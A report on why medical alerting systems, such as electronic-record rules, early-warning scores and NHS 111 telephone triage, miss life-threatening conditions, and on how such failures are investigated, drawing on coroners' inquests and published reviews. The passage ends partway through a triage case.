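# How medical alerting systems miss life-threatening conditions, and how the failures are investigated

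## What a missed alert is and where it can be lost

In spring 2022, a patient of the VA Central Ohio Healthcare System, which treats US military veterans, missed a mental health appointment. A fault in the new electronic record kept the missed visit out of the queue that prompts staff to keep calling. The patient died of an accidental overdose within two months, and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) concluded in *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) that the lack of contact may have contributed to the death.

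Medical alerting systems are the software and devices that warn a clinician, a call handler or a patient of possible danger. Most are clinical decision support, software that uses information about a patient to give a warning or a recommendation. An alert is a warning from such software, while an alarm comes from a bedside or wearable monitor. A missed alert is a dangerous condition for which the system produced no warning, or produced one that did not arrive, that nobody noticed, or that nobody acted on in time. The Ohio prompt concerned scheduling rather than diagnosis, but it was also meant to make someone act before the patient came to harm.

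An alerting system can work exactly as designed and still miss a patient if its designers set a limit in the wrong place. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, define a malfunction as a system not functioning as it was designed or expected to. The 2025 paper *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* uses a wider definition that covers any undesired output, with causes including faulty logic, wrong medical content and poor screen design. Readers of an inquiry need to know which definition it used, because under a narrow one it can correctly report "no malfunction" in a system that missed a dying patient.

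### Kinds of system

This report covers five kinds of alerting system. The most familiar is the rule-based alert inside the electronic patient record. For example, one rule at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston applied to patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. If such a patient had gone a year without a thyroid test, the record displayed a suggestion to order one, because the drug often disturbs the thyroid. This type of software is called an expert system, in which people write the rules and the computer applies them.

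Monitor alarms are simpler. A device at the bedside or on the patient's body measures heart rate, oxygen or breathing, compares each reading with a limit, and sounds an alarm when a reading passes that limit.

Predictive scores combine several measurements into one number. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, adds up points for abnormal vital signs according to a fixed table. Other scores are calculated by statistical models, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with a widely used American patient record system. These models are fitted to the records of past patients.

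In scripted telephone triage, a call handler who may have no clinical training reads questions from a branching script on a screen, and the caller's answers determine the next question and eventually the level of urgency. Chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to generate replies) have no such script. The patient describes symptoms in ordinary words, and the warning, if there is one, is a sentence in the reply that advises urgent care. Often there is no separate rule or score for an investigator to examine afterwards.

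### Early history

Rule-based medical alerts came out of research on expert systems. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford University in the early 1970s, had about 600 rules for identifying dangerous bacteria and choosing antibiotics. It never entered routine use, largely because a physician had to type in the answers to its questions. HELP, at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, took its data from the hospital's own systems. *The HELP Hospital Information System* (Gardner, Pryor and Warner, 1999), written by its builders, traces the idea to an incident in a heart surgery unit where coloured lights showed each patient's state. Warner saw a yellow light, which meant an abnormal trend, and found the nurse taking the patient's blood pressure by hand, although a catheter was already measuring it. The computer had given her nothing she could interpret. The patient was developing cardiac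 tamponade, in which fluid around the heart stops it from filling, and surgeons operated again at once. The team then set out to encode the reasoning that had led to the diagnosis, so that the computer could recognise the pattern in another patient. By the late 1990s, HELP paged the nurse about a potassium result of 6.2, which is dangerously high. Other hospitals could not easily reuse such rules, and in June 1989 specialists met at Columbia University's Arden Homestead to agree on a common format. *The arden syntax for medical logic modules* (Pryor and Hripcsak, 1993) describes the result, the Arden Syntax, which the Australian Digital Health Agency still lists as an active standard.

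### The chain from patient to treatment

An alert can help a patient only if six steps succeed. A person or system records information about the patient, a rule or model processes it, and the result crosses a threshold. For a predictive score, the threshold is the lowest value that triggers an alert. The alert then reaches a person, the person notices it, and treatment follows. A failure at any step can leave the patient without help, but failures at different steps leave different evidence.

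Information can be missing because the patient is so ill. The coroner's report *Tracey Farndon*, published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales, describes a woman who arrived at an emergency department in April 2023 with a blood pressure too low for staff to record. Staff did not calculate a NEWS2 score (the current version of NEWS) or recognise that she probably had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The inquest found that delayed diagnosis and treatment, and neglect, contributed to her death. The missing reading was itself a danger sign, but a score that needs a blood pressure value cannot take that sign into account, whether a nurse or a computer calculates it.

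Even when the information is available, the rule still has to run on it. Pryor and Hripcsak print a sample rule that starts when the system receives a new count of neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria. The rule retrieves the last two counts from the past week and looks for an order for a particular antibiotic combination that can lower them. If the patient is taking the drug, the latest count is below 1,000 per cubic millimetre and the count is falling, the rule writes a caution. If the search finds no drug order, the rule ends without writing a caution. Pryor and Hripcsak point out that a physician would disregard a potassium result from four years ago, or an impossible value of 56.6, but whoever writes a rule must foresee every such case. Hospitals also name and store data differently, so each must rewrite the part of the rule that searches its records, and a medically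 sound rule that works in one hospital can fail to produce an alert in another.

Sometimes a suitable rule exists but isn't used where the patient is being treated. Dhananji Dona, who was miscarrying and had sepsis, died in October 2024. According to the coroner's report *Dhananji Dona*, she was in the emergency department, but only the hospital's maternity department used the early-warning score designed for pregnant women, despite national guidance to use it everywhere. According to evidence given at the inquest, she would have survived with earlier diagnosis and treatment.

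An alert can also be missed at the threshold, even when every component is working. *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation* describes software at Intermountain, the hospital group that includes LDS Hospital, for detecting possible acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The software runs when a new blood oxygen reading or chest X-ray arrives. A language-processing program searches the X-ray report for signs of disease in both lungs. The tool also requires the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the inhaled air, adjusted for altitude, to be below 255, since lower ratios are more dangerous. A patient with a ratio of 260 gets no alert, and the system logs no error.

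In the Ohio case, the alert failed at delivery. Staff had marked the appointment as missed, but the software did not send that information to the schedulers' queue. The psychologist and an assistant each telephoned once that day and a letter was sent, but nobody made the required three calls on separate days. VA OIG also criticised the clinicians' assessment of the patient, so the software fault was one of several weaknesses in the patient's care. Philips's remote cardiac monitoring service failed at a similar point, when heart events that patients' monitors had recorded did not reach the technicians who should have reviewed them.

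Staff can miss or ignore a warning even when it reaches them. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies that examined alerting, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Frequent false alarms led some staff to ignore alarms, including ones that could have signalled a real decline, and some staff deliberately switched alarms off. Researchers call this loss of response alert fatigue.

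One death in the north of England involved several links at once. Emily Harkleroad, aged 31, collapsed on 18 December 2022 and died early the next morning at the University Hospital of North Durham of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Two months earlier, the hospital had replaced its record system. The assistant coroner heard that the old emergency department screen had marked each patient's urgency in red, amber or green, while the new one showed symbols that staff had to click (Sutton, 2024, *Emily Harkleroad*). According to the reply from County Durham and Darlington NHS Foundation Trust (2024), which runs the hospital, nurses were meant to enter vital signs in a mobile app that calculated NEWS and advised on when to call for help. Staff had instead typed two of Harkleroad's three sets of observations into a desktop computer, which bypassed that advice. The app's messages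 to senior staff were active on the wards but not in the emergency department. A second list put the patients with the highest scores at the top, but the department's large screen did not show that list.

Errors and delays also kept Harkleroad from getting the anticoagulant that would probably have saved her, even though staff had already recognised pulmonary embolism as the likely diagnosis. A red mark on the screen would not have identified her condition, but it might have brought a senior doctor sooner, which was the benefit Sutton had in mind. An inquiry that examined only the missing colours would have found a real defect but would not have explained the failure to treat her.

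### Why an absent alert is hard to notice

Users can often see that a false alert is wrong, but when an alert is missing, the screen looks the same as it would for a healthy patient. The Boston cases in Wright and colleagues show how much this difference affects whether a malfunction is discovered. After a software upgrade, the record began to show reminders for the wrong patients, including one suggesting a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. Many users reported the problem immediately.

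In November 2009, the record's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the amiodarone rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code and continued to trigger alerts. New patients had the new code, but the rule applied only after a year on the drug, so the fault had no visible effect for the first year. After that, the firing rate, the number of alerts in a given period, fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. One of the researchers discovered the fault in February 2013 while demonstrating the system, when the alert failed to appear for test patients who should have triggered it. The team repaired it the next day.

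Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) later collected nine faults from several health organisations in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, and chance again played a part in their discovery. Three of the false alerts were found because clinicians dismissed them with typed comments such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!" One of the silent faults affected an alert for smokers who were receiving no treatment to help them quit. The alert's list of such treatments included varenicline, so when a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, the software counted it as a treatment for smoking and withheld the alert for smokers who used it. One of the researchers happened to see a Facebook advertisement for the spray and thought to check the list.

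Hospitals nevertheless rely mostly on users to find faults. The 2016 paper includes a survey of 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians who oversee clinical software in American hospitals. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and only six from reviewing performance reports. The sample was small and the researchers did not claim it was representative, so the figures cannot show how common malfunctions are nationally. They do suggest that hospitals' knowledge of faults is biased, because a list built mainly from complaints will overrepresent noisy faults relative to silent ones.

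### Counting the misses

A missed alert leaves little trace, so counting alerts cannot show how many patients a system missed. To count them, investigators have to start with the patients who had the condition. In the invented example below, a system monitors 1,000 patients, of whom 20 have a dangerous condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 8 | 49 | 57 |
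| System does not flag the patient | 12 | 931 | 943 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 8 of 57, or 14%.

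The system is right about 939 patients in 1,000, an accuracy of almost 94%, but it misses 12 of the 20 who are in danger. Accuracy is of little use when a condition is rare, because it depends mostly on the many patients who don't have the condition. A system that was switched off would be right about 980 patients and miss all 20 in danger. Clinicians are also unlikely to discover the problem from experience, since only 12 of the 943 patients without a flag, about 1.3%, have the condition.

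Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had it, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the system would flag 80 sick patients and 40 healthy ones. The positive predictive value would rise from 14% to 67%. A figure from an intensive care unit may therefore be a poor guide to a general ward, where far fewer patients are in danger.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for another. Suppose the hospital lowers it, so that the system flags 16 of the 20 sick patients and specificity falls to 80%. Misses drop from 12 to 4, but false alerts rise from 49 to 196 and positive predictive value falls to under 8%. Accuracy also falls to 80%, even though the system now finds twice as many sick patients. Staff would have 212 alerts to answer instead of 57, and the eight additional patients could benefit only if staff still responded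 to their alerts.

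## Securing the evidence and rebuilding the timeline

An investigation usually starts with one patient who has come to harm, and at first nobody may suspect the software. *Investigations of Health IT–related Deaths, Serious Injuries or Unsafe Conditions* (Castro, Buczkowski and colleagues, 2015) examined 3,375 reports of deaths, serious injuries and other grave events that American healthcare organisations had sent to the Joint Commission, which accredits them. Information technology had contributed to 120 of these events, which affected 125 patients and killed 66 of them. The technology was usually a background weakness that the organisations found only by analysing the whole event. Because reporting was voluntary, the figures cannot show how often such events happen.

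A Joint Commission alert suggested that hospitals check whether information technology contributed to each patient safety event, according to the National Law Review's *Joint Commission Issues Health IT Related Patient Safety Alert*. Without this check, investigators may never consider the possibility. ECRI (2026), an American patient safety organisation, surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, and found that 35% were unsure whether they had encountered a wrong or misleading AI output in the past year.

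### The first days

Other patients may be relying on the same faulty software, so protecting them comes before explaining what happened. Sometimes a workaround is available at once. At the Durham hospital where Emily Harkleroad died, the software's advice on calling for help could have been restored the same day by telling staff to enter observations only in the mobile app. Where no workaround exists, staff can check patients by hand, for example by calculating early-warning scores on paper.

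Deciding whether to switch off an alert is harder when it misses patients than when it produces false warnings. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, switching it off would also lose the alerts for the 8 patients in danger whom the system found. It is usually better to leave such an alert running, add manual checks, and warn staff that a patient without an alert may still be in danger. Switching it off makes more sense when its output misleads people, for instance by labelling sick patients as low risk.

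Someone must be able to make that decision at any hour. At a Veterans Affairs hospital that Castro and colleagues visited, a vendor updated the system for electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) at the end of a week, and no user could see any results over the weekend. The vendor's staff had left, and the hospital's equipment engineers were not available. *Organizational Responsibilities* (2025), a voluntary self-assessment guide from the US government's health IT office (ONC), recommends written instructions and authority that allow anyone in the IT department to switch off an AI system at any hour, and a procedure for working without it. ONC rates the strength of its AI recommendation as medium.

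A quick repair can destroy evidence. If a hospital overwrites a faulty rule without keeping a copy, nobody can later test what the old rule did. Staff should copy the rule, its settings and any lists it uses before they change anything, unless the delay would put patients at risk.

The hospital should tell the patient or family early what it knows, what it does not yet know, and that it is examining the software. It is too soon to say that a working alert would have prevented the harm. Relatives may remember when the patient became confused or when they asked for help, and their phones may hold timestamped messages and photographs. If the patient consulted a health app or chatbot, the conversation may exist only in the patient's account, so the hospital should ask the family not to delete it. Deadlines for formal notification differ between countries.

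On the same day, the hospital should ask its IT department and every vendor involved to stop the automatic deletion of relevant logs. The request should name the patient, the systems and the period, which should start well before the event because the cause may be a change from months earlier. The logs may not go back that far. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, organisations that use such systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months, as the consulting firm Cognizant notes in *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026). The amiodarone fault lasted more than three years, so a hospital that kept logs for only six months would have lost those from when the firing rate began to fall.

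The investigating team needs someone who can read the system's configuration, the settings that determine where a rule runs, which data it uses and whom it warns. The reviews that Castro and colleagues read contained little technical detail, which suggested to them that clinical staff had done the work without IT specialists, equipment engineers or vendors. They thought this could explain why their 120 events included no failures in the connections between systems, although other researchers had found such failures. This is an inference from how the hospitals wrote their reports, but it is plausible, because a team of nurses and doctors would have no obvious way to discover that one server had stopped sending data to another.

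The right specialist can be hard to find. In England, hospitals appoint clinical safety officers to manage the risks of their software. HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 report by the national body that investigates patient safety, found that these officers may have too little time for the work, and that digital safety and patient safety teams may operate separately. The investigation covered prescribing software, but HSSIB considers that its findings may apply to other digital systems. An investigation may also need more than one specialist. Staff at the Veterans Affairs hospital told Castro and colleagues that no single person could access all the servers, so it was difficult to tell whether a connection was down. The person who built or approved the alert should give evidence, but someone else on the team should also be able to interpret it.

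### What each record can prove

No single log covers every step from the patient to the treatment. The table lists the main records and what each can and cannot establish.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and test results, with the time measured and the time filed | What data the software had at each moment | Whether someone at the bedside had already recognised the danger |
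| Rule or model version | Which logic and threshold applied | Whether that version ran for this patient |
| History of configuration changes | Who changed a threshold, list or setting, and when | Whether the change affected this patient |
| Alert log | Whether the software ran, and its result | Whether the result reached anyone |
| Suppression log | Whether a setting withheld the alert, for example because a similar one had just appeared | Whether withholding it was reasonable |
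| Delivery records from pagers, phones and work queues | When a message left, and which device received it | Whether anyone read it |
| Screen-access records | Which user opened which page, and when | What that user noticed or understood |
| Staffing records | Who was on duty, and for how many patients | What any one person did |

A patient's chart normally shows results in the order staff measured them, so the delay between measuring a result and filing it is easy to overlook. At one academic medical center, Castro and colleagues found that an older record system sent updates to the new one once an hour, and sent nursing notes only after someone had signed them. A nearby group of clinics received emergency department records only after the physician had signed them, and the group's policy allowed up to 30 days for signing. Investigators should also compare the clocks of the monitor, the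 record system and the paging system. If two clocks differ by several minutes, a page can appear to have been sent before the reading that triggered it.

Investigators need to compare what clinicians ordered with what came back, because someone who reads only the results has no reason to notice that one is missing. The same group of clinics once ordered a set of 20 laboratory results and received 19, and the missing result was the critical one.

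Identifying the version is becoming harder as hospitals buy software that vendors update often. ONC recommends that hospitals keep an inventory of their AI systems, with the current version, deployment date and people responsible for each. It also recommends logging every use, with the version, date and time, patient, responsible clinician, input data and output. The log is more useful for investigating a death from last year, because it shows which version produced a particular output, while the inventory may list only the current version. But ONC does not list when each input was filed or whether the output reached anyone. A hospital that followed the recommendations could still be unable to tell whether an alert was late because a measurement was filed late or because the calculation was slow, or whether a clinician ignored a page or never received it.

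NHS Resolution, which covers English hospitals against negligence claims, advises them in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* to record which AI tools, and which versions, were in use at a particular time. It also recommends controlling changes to the thresholds that staff use to monitor a model's performance and recording why clinicians followed or overrode a recommendation, neither of which ONC's log covers. The stated purpose is to help hospitals defend against claims, but a safety investigator needs the same records.

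The law firm Weightmans expects coroners to ask about AI as well. Its paper *When AI Comes To The Coroner's Court* (2026) advises healthcare providers to check whether they could reconstruct an AI tool's role in a patient's care months or years later. Its list of material to preserve includes risk assessments, training materials and monitoring records, which show what the organisation knew about a danger before the event. In England, two of the most useful documents are the hazard log, which describes the ways a system could harm patients and the controls for each, and the clinical safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the system is safe to use. National standards require both, but HSSIB found no national oversight or enforcement of compliance, so investigators may find these documents out of date. If the hazard log already lists the fault that harmed the patient, investigators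 also have to explain why the control did not work.

Software records cannot show what people understood. A nurse may open a page and look only at the medication list, and a doctor may learn of a warning from a colleague without opening the record. Investigators should interview staff while memories are fresh, once staff know what legal protection their statements have. They should also collect paper notes, because Castro and colleagues found that clinicians missed important information when a hospital kept some of it on paper and some on a computer.

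### Sorting the case

The Joint Commission's framework for analysing a serious event has 24 questions. Some, such as whether staff used the available technology as intended, helped Castro and colleagues recognise that technology had played a part, but they are too general to identify the step that failed. The following questions are more useful for a missed alert, because each answer determines where to look next.

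1. Was the necessary information in the system in time? If not, find out who or what should have measured, entered or transferred it.
2. Did the software run on that information? If not, look for a disabled rule, a changed code, or a department where the software was not active.
3. Did the result cross the threshold, or meet the rule's conditions? If not, the software may have worked as designed, and the investigation turns to whether the rule, model or threshold was suitable.
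4. Did the warning reach a person's screen, phone or pager? If not, examine suppression settings, work queues and lists of recipients.
5. Did anyone see it? If not, examine the screen design, the workload and the number of other alerts.
6. Did anyone act on it in time? If not, find out what they understood, what they decided and what prevented treatment.

The first "no" identifies a failure, but the team should keep investigating. Fixing that step may only expose the next failure, as a better screen might have done in Harkleroad's case. The team should also repeat the questions for every point where a warning could have helped, since a patient who deteriorates over several hours may pass through the chain more than once.

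"Unknown" is a legitimate answer to any of the questions. If the alert log has no entry for a patient, the software may not have run, or may have run without keeping a record of results below the threshold. Investigators can try to find out which by looking at the entries for other patients on the same ward that night.

### An invented sepsis case

In this invented case, a patient on a surgical ward develops sepsis two days after an operation. The hospital's software gives points for abnormal vital signs, recalculates the score whenever someone files a new value, and pages a doctor when the score reaches 5. At 01:50 the patient's oxygen level, pulse and temperature are each worth one point, and the blood pressure is normal, so the score is 3. At 02:10 a nurse measures a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading) of 92, which is worth two more points.

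| Event | When it happened | When the system recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse measures a full set of vital signs (score 3) | 01:50 | 01:52 |
| Nurse measures a blood pressure of 92 | 02:10 | 04:40 |
| Software calculates a score of 5 and pages the doctor | 04:41 | 04:41 |
| Doctor opens the patient's record | 04:52 | 04:52 |
| Doctor orders antibiotics | 05:00 | 05:00 |
| Nurse gives antibiotics | 05:50 | 05:55 |

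The chart shows a blood pressure of 92 at 02:10, enough to bring the score to 5, and a page at 04:41. The filing time shows that the software received the reading at 04:40 and paged the doctor within about a minute. A reviewer who reads only the chart is likely to conclude, wrongly, that the software or the paging system took two and a half hours to warn anyone.

Antibiotics came 220 minutes after the low reading. For the first 150 of those minutes, the reading was on a piece of paper in the nurse's pocket. The software took one minute, and the remaining 69 passed between the page and the treatment, including 50 between the order and the first dose. A faster paging system could have saved at most a minute.

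The investigation should also look beyond the nurse. The staffing record shows that she was alone with 11 patients because a colleague had gone to help on another ward. The hospital had also chosen a system that could not warn anyone until a nurse had time to type in the reading. Investigators would need to ask whether she recognised the reading as dangerous and tried to reach a doctor, since she could have called for help without the software. They would also need to ask why the first dose took 50 minutes.

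Many alert rules exclude old values, for good reason. If this rule had used only blood pressures from the previous two hours, the late entry would not have produced an alert. The alert log would then have shown no score of 5 that night, although the patient's condition was the same.

### Replaying the case

Investigators can test a tentative explanation from the logs with a replay, which means running the patient's data through the software again. They first obtain the rule or model as it was on the day of the failure, with the same threshold, code lists and ward settings. They install it on a test system, where it cannot page anyone or change a live record. Then they enter the data in the order staff and devices filed it, so that each calculation uses only what the record contained at that moment.

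Using the finished chart instead is a serious mistake. In the invented case, a replay in order of measurement would produce an alert at 02:10, when the live software did not yet have the reading. The investigators would then look for a nonexistent fault to explain why the real alert came so late.

Investigators also need to check their copy of the alerting system by replaying the records of patients who did receive alerts. If the copy does not reproduce those alerts at the right times, it differs from the live system, and its failure to produce an alert for the harmed patient proves little. Once the copy passes this check, they can change one thing at a time. In the invented case, filing the low blood pressure at 02:12 would bring the alert forward to about 02:13, which confirms that late filing delayed the warning. This result does not show whether the patient would have survived with earlier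 treatment.

Replays are most practical when the hospital wrote the rule and keeps old copies. When a vendor runs the software on its own servers, the hospital may have no copy of any version, and only the vendor can run the test. Because the vendor has an interest in the result, the hospital should choose the test patients, supply the data and ask for the complete output. If the vendor has updated the software several times since the event, it may be unable to restore the old version, and the original log of inputs and outputs is then the best evidence available. Running the case on the current version shows whether patients are at risk now, but an alert from that version does not prove that the old one would have produced it.

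Language models add another difficulty, because the same model can give different replies to the same message. The reply may also depend on the earlier conversation, hidden instructions from the company that built the product, and any documents the product searched. So a product name and version number would not be enough to recreate the conditions of the original conversation. NHS Resolution advises hospitals to record the specific literature an AI tool points to, particularly when patients use the tool themselves.

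Investigators therefore need to run the case many times and report how often the dangerous reply appears. If a chatbot fails to advise urgent care in 5% of runs, there is about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that 20 replays will all give the right advice and the team will miss the problem. The team would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Replays show only how often the model fails under the test conditions, so the team needs the saved conversation to establish what the chatbot advised this patient.

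## When the danger is not captured: telephone triage and health chatbots

When a patient dies after a telephone triage call, investigators have a recording of the conversation, which they rarely have after a death on a ward. They can compare what the caller described with the answers the call handler selected on the screen. In most of the deaths below, a relative described a danger sign, or could have done so if the handler had used clearer words, but the sign was never entered into the software in a form that raised the patient's priority enough.

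### From answers to a level of urgency

NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent medical problems, uses decision-support software called NHS Pathways for every call. More than half of the country's 999 emergency services also use it. The software supports over 2.5 million assessments a month, according to NHS England's reply to a *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026). Most call handlers are "health advisors" with no clinical qualification.

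The handler first checks for immediate threats to life, then picks the pathway that fits the caller's main problem, such as vomiting or abdominal pain. The questions cover the most dangerous possibilities first and milder ones later. The assessment ends as soon as the answers are enough to determine a level of urgency, known as a disposition. The highest is a Category 1 ambulance, followed by a Category 2 ambulance, which has a target of 18 minutes. Lower dispositions include a call from a doctor within an hour or contact with a local service within several hours.

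One answer about a small child's breathing can determine whether a call gets a Category 1 ambulance. NHS England's *Response to Query Regarding Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026) sets out the sequence of questions for children aged one to four. If the handler records the child as unconscious, they next ask whether the child is breathing in and out normally. "No" or "not sure" produces a Category 1 ambulance. After a "yes", the handler asks whether the child takes at least two breaths every 10 seconds, and then whether the breathing is noisy. A worrying or uncertain answer to either question also produces Category 1.

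If the handler records the child as conscious, an early question is whether the child is "fighting desperately for every breath". On-screen notes list possible signs, such as grunting or being unable to cry properly. Even if the answer is "yes", further questions determine whether the child gets Category 1 or Category 2. A gasping child recorded as conscious may therefore wait longer for an ambulance.

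Handlers learn to probe vague answers. When a call is at or beyond the limits of their knowledge (a "complex call"), they are supposed to leave the script and transfer it to a clinician. They should also turn to a clinician after three "not sure" answers. A clinician must be available at all hours.

Handlers can type anything else the caller mentions into a free-text box, but these notes don't affect the disposition. If the script has no question about a danger sign, a handler can therefore record the sign word for word without changing the patient's priority. After Jennifer Withey died in 2017, the coroner suggested that symptoms typed into the box, such as signs of sepsis, could trigger a warning. Worwood (2019), in *Inquest into the death of Jennifer Mary Withey*, rejected the idea on behalf of NHS Digital, which then ran the software. He argued that notes might contradict the selected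 answers, and that handlers lack the knowledge to describe symptoms accurately. He added that the script has to balance missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. At the current volume, raising the urgency of just 1% of assessments would affect 25,000 people a month, and ambulances sent unnecessarily would be unavailable to people who need them.

### Questions missing from the script

Sebastian Hibberd, aged six, died in Plymouth on 12 October 2015 of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another and blocks it. Callers had told NHS 111 that he was delirious, had cold hands and feet, and was vomiting green fluid. A children's surgeon told the inquest that these were three red flags, as BBC News reported in *NHS 'missed opportunities' to save boy with green vomit*.

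Coroners in England and Wales who see a risk of further deaths must report it to organisations that could act. Those organisations must reply but need not make changes. Patient Safety Learning's *Prevention of future deaths* summarises the concerns that the coroner, Ian Arrow, raised about Sebastian's case. The script for children over five had no question about cold hands and feet. Its question about green vomit was only for children who had been in severe pain for more than four hours, so the handler would not have reached it in Sebastian's case. Arrow also thought that the questions about pain did not allow a meaningful assessment of a child, and he saw no sign that NHS Pathways had reviewed how handlers refer unusual cases to clinicians. These gaps remained at the end of the inquest, more than three years after the death. NHS Digital said publicly that it would "ensure any necessary lessons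 are learned", according to BBC News' *Sebastian Hibberd*.

The script included a question about green vomit, but this patient's answers could not lead to it. To discover this, an investigator has to follow those answers through the script one at a time, because checking only whether the script covered green vomit would not reveal the problem.

William Mead, a one-year-old from Cornwall, died of sepsis in 2014 after a long chest infection. His mother told the BBC that NHS 111 had judged his condition non-urgent and promised a call back within six hours, according to the Independent article *Melissa Mead*. A doctor rang after three hours, and William died overnight. NHS England (2016) carried out a root cause analysis, a structured review of how the incident happened, covering his GP practice, NHS 111 and the out-of-hours doctors.

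The review of William Mead's case found that NHS Pathways was not sensitive enough to warning signs of sepsis, such as a sudden drop in temperature (Pulse, *NHS 111 'not sensitive enough' to pick up potentially fatal conditions*). It also criticised the call handler, who had been in the job for only a few weeks, and suggested that a medically trained person would have recognised the urgency (IBTimes UK, *William Mead*). The failures went beyond the telephone call, as Mead's GP had not recorded all the relevant information and the out-of-hours service could not see his records (The Week, *William Mead*).

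NHS England (2016) accepted that it needed to review the script's sensitivity to sepsis. It delayed a new release of the script so that it could change the questions, including one about whether a toddler, infant or newborn was "severely ill". Better training alone would have been a weak remedy, because a parent or new call handler could easily mistake a falling temperature for a sign of recovery, and the script was meant to supply the medical knowledge they lacked.

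### Questions that callers misunderstood

Roman Barr, aged 22, died of an asthma attack on 14 December 2023. His lips were bluish when his family first called for an ambulance, but nobody asked whether they were blue or grey, and the handler never learned that they were. One question was whether he was "a deathly colour", but Lee (2026), in *Roman Barr*, found that his father did not understand it. His father had told the handler that Roman, who was of mixed ethnicity, had a darker skin tone.

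Roman was assigned to Category 2, and no ambulance was available for several hours. His heart stopped as his family drove him to hospital. Lee, the coroner, concluded that clearer wording would probably have led to a Category 1 response, and that earlier help from an ambulance crew would probably have saved him. She blamed the ambulance shortage on delays in handing patients over to hospitals. A review before the inquest had recommended changing the question, but those responsible for the script refused.

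In its reply to Lee's *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2026), NHS England explained that the question is meant to detect shock, a dangerous failure of the circulation, and that handlers had used it since before 2005. NHS England revised the question in November 2020 to work better for people with darker skin, and added training on skin colour the next year. In June 2025, after feedback about Roman's death, it lowered the threshold for a Category 1 ambulance in asthma, so that either signs of shock or an altered mental state is enough. This should help patients whose callers recognise one of those signs, but it helps less when a caller cannot interpret "deathly colour", because the software still depends on the caller's answer.

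A misunderstanding can also arise when everyone answers honestly. South Central Ambulance Service (2025) described a woman who called eight weeks after giving birth, with sore breasts and feeling very unwell. She was expressing milk rather than feeding the baby directly, so the handler answered "no" to a question about breastfeeding. That answer led to a recommendation of a GP within six hours, while a "yes" would have meant speaking to one within an hour. A GP who reviewed the case was worried about sepsis. NHS Pathways agreed to improve the notes that accompany the question.

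### Patients whom the script did not fit

Hannah Royle, aged 16, was autistic, had a severe learning disability and could not speak. On 20 June 2020 her father called NHS 111 because she was vomiting, and was promised contact from a doctor within 12 hours. Less than three hours later her mother called back. Hannah was still retching and could not keep fluids down, her abdomen was "tight as a drum", and her mother feared a blockage.

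The handler followed the abdominal pain pathway, recorded three "not sure" answers and consulted the clinical adviser on duty, who told the handler to ask more questions. The handler then asked Hannah's mother to take her to hospital. Hannah's heart stopped on the way. Her stomach had twisted and filled with fluid, and she died on 1 July from the brain damage that followed the cardiac arrest.

In *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Deaths* (2021), Henderson concluded that neglect had contributed to the death. Two of her six concerns were about the staff. On both calls, the handlers had not completed the algorithm correctly, had not taken account of Hannah's disabilities, and had not recognised that the call was complex. She also considered the clinical adviser's skills "wholly inadequate" for the job. Two more concerns were about the script, which made no allowance for disability and had an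 abdominal pain pathway that could not distinguish well enough between the many possible causes. The other two were that callers risked being misled about what NHS 111 could do, and that the title "health advisor" implied professional expertise that handlers did not have.

NHS Digital (2021) replied that both calls should have gone to a clinician instead of through the abdominal pain pathway. It explained that handlers do not routinely ask about medical history because this could delay questions about life-threatening symptoms, and because handlers could not safely judge the significance of the history. NHS Digital reviewed the pathway with two medical colleges and left it unchanged, but added training on learning disabilities.

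On the second call, the three uncertain answers triggered the safeguard of consulting a clinician, but the clinical adviser sent the handler back to the script. An investigator who checked only whether the handler had sought help would have missed this failure.

A more recent dispute concerned Muluembet Yohanes, who had had brain surgery and died in February 2025. After her death, the London Ambulance Service proposed mentioning neurosurgery in the notes for the head injury and vomiting pathways. NHS England declined in August 2026 because the script is organised by symptoms and could not include every procedure. The vomiting pathway includes a question about operations in the past seven days, but an assessment can end before the handler reaches it. Patients whose hospital has told them what to do if they get worse also have a separate route.

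The coroner had also pointed out that there was no question about whether a patient's surgical team had given advice on warning signs. One such question could cover every kind of surgery, whereas listing every operation would be impractical. NHS England considers the existing route sufficient, although it is reviewing the training so that handlers consider the route even when callers do not mention an operation.

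### Disagreements about breathing

At 05:31 on 26 June 2024, NHS 111 received a call about Oscar Keenan, a 30-day-old baby who was having difficulty breathing. A GP rang back within the hour and sent the family straight to hospital, where Oscar died of sepsis that day. He had been born with a urinary tract obstruction and had not been receiving the antibiotics meant to prevent infection.

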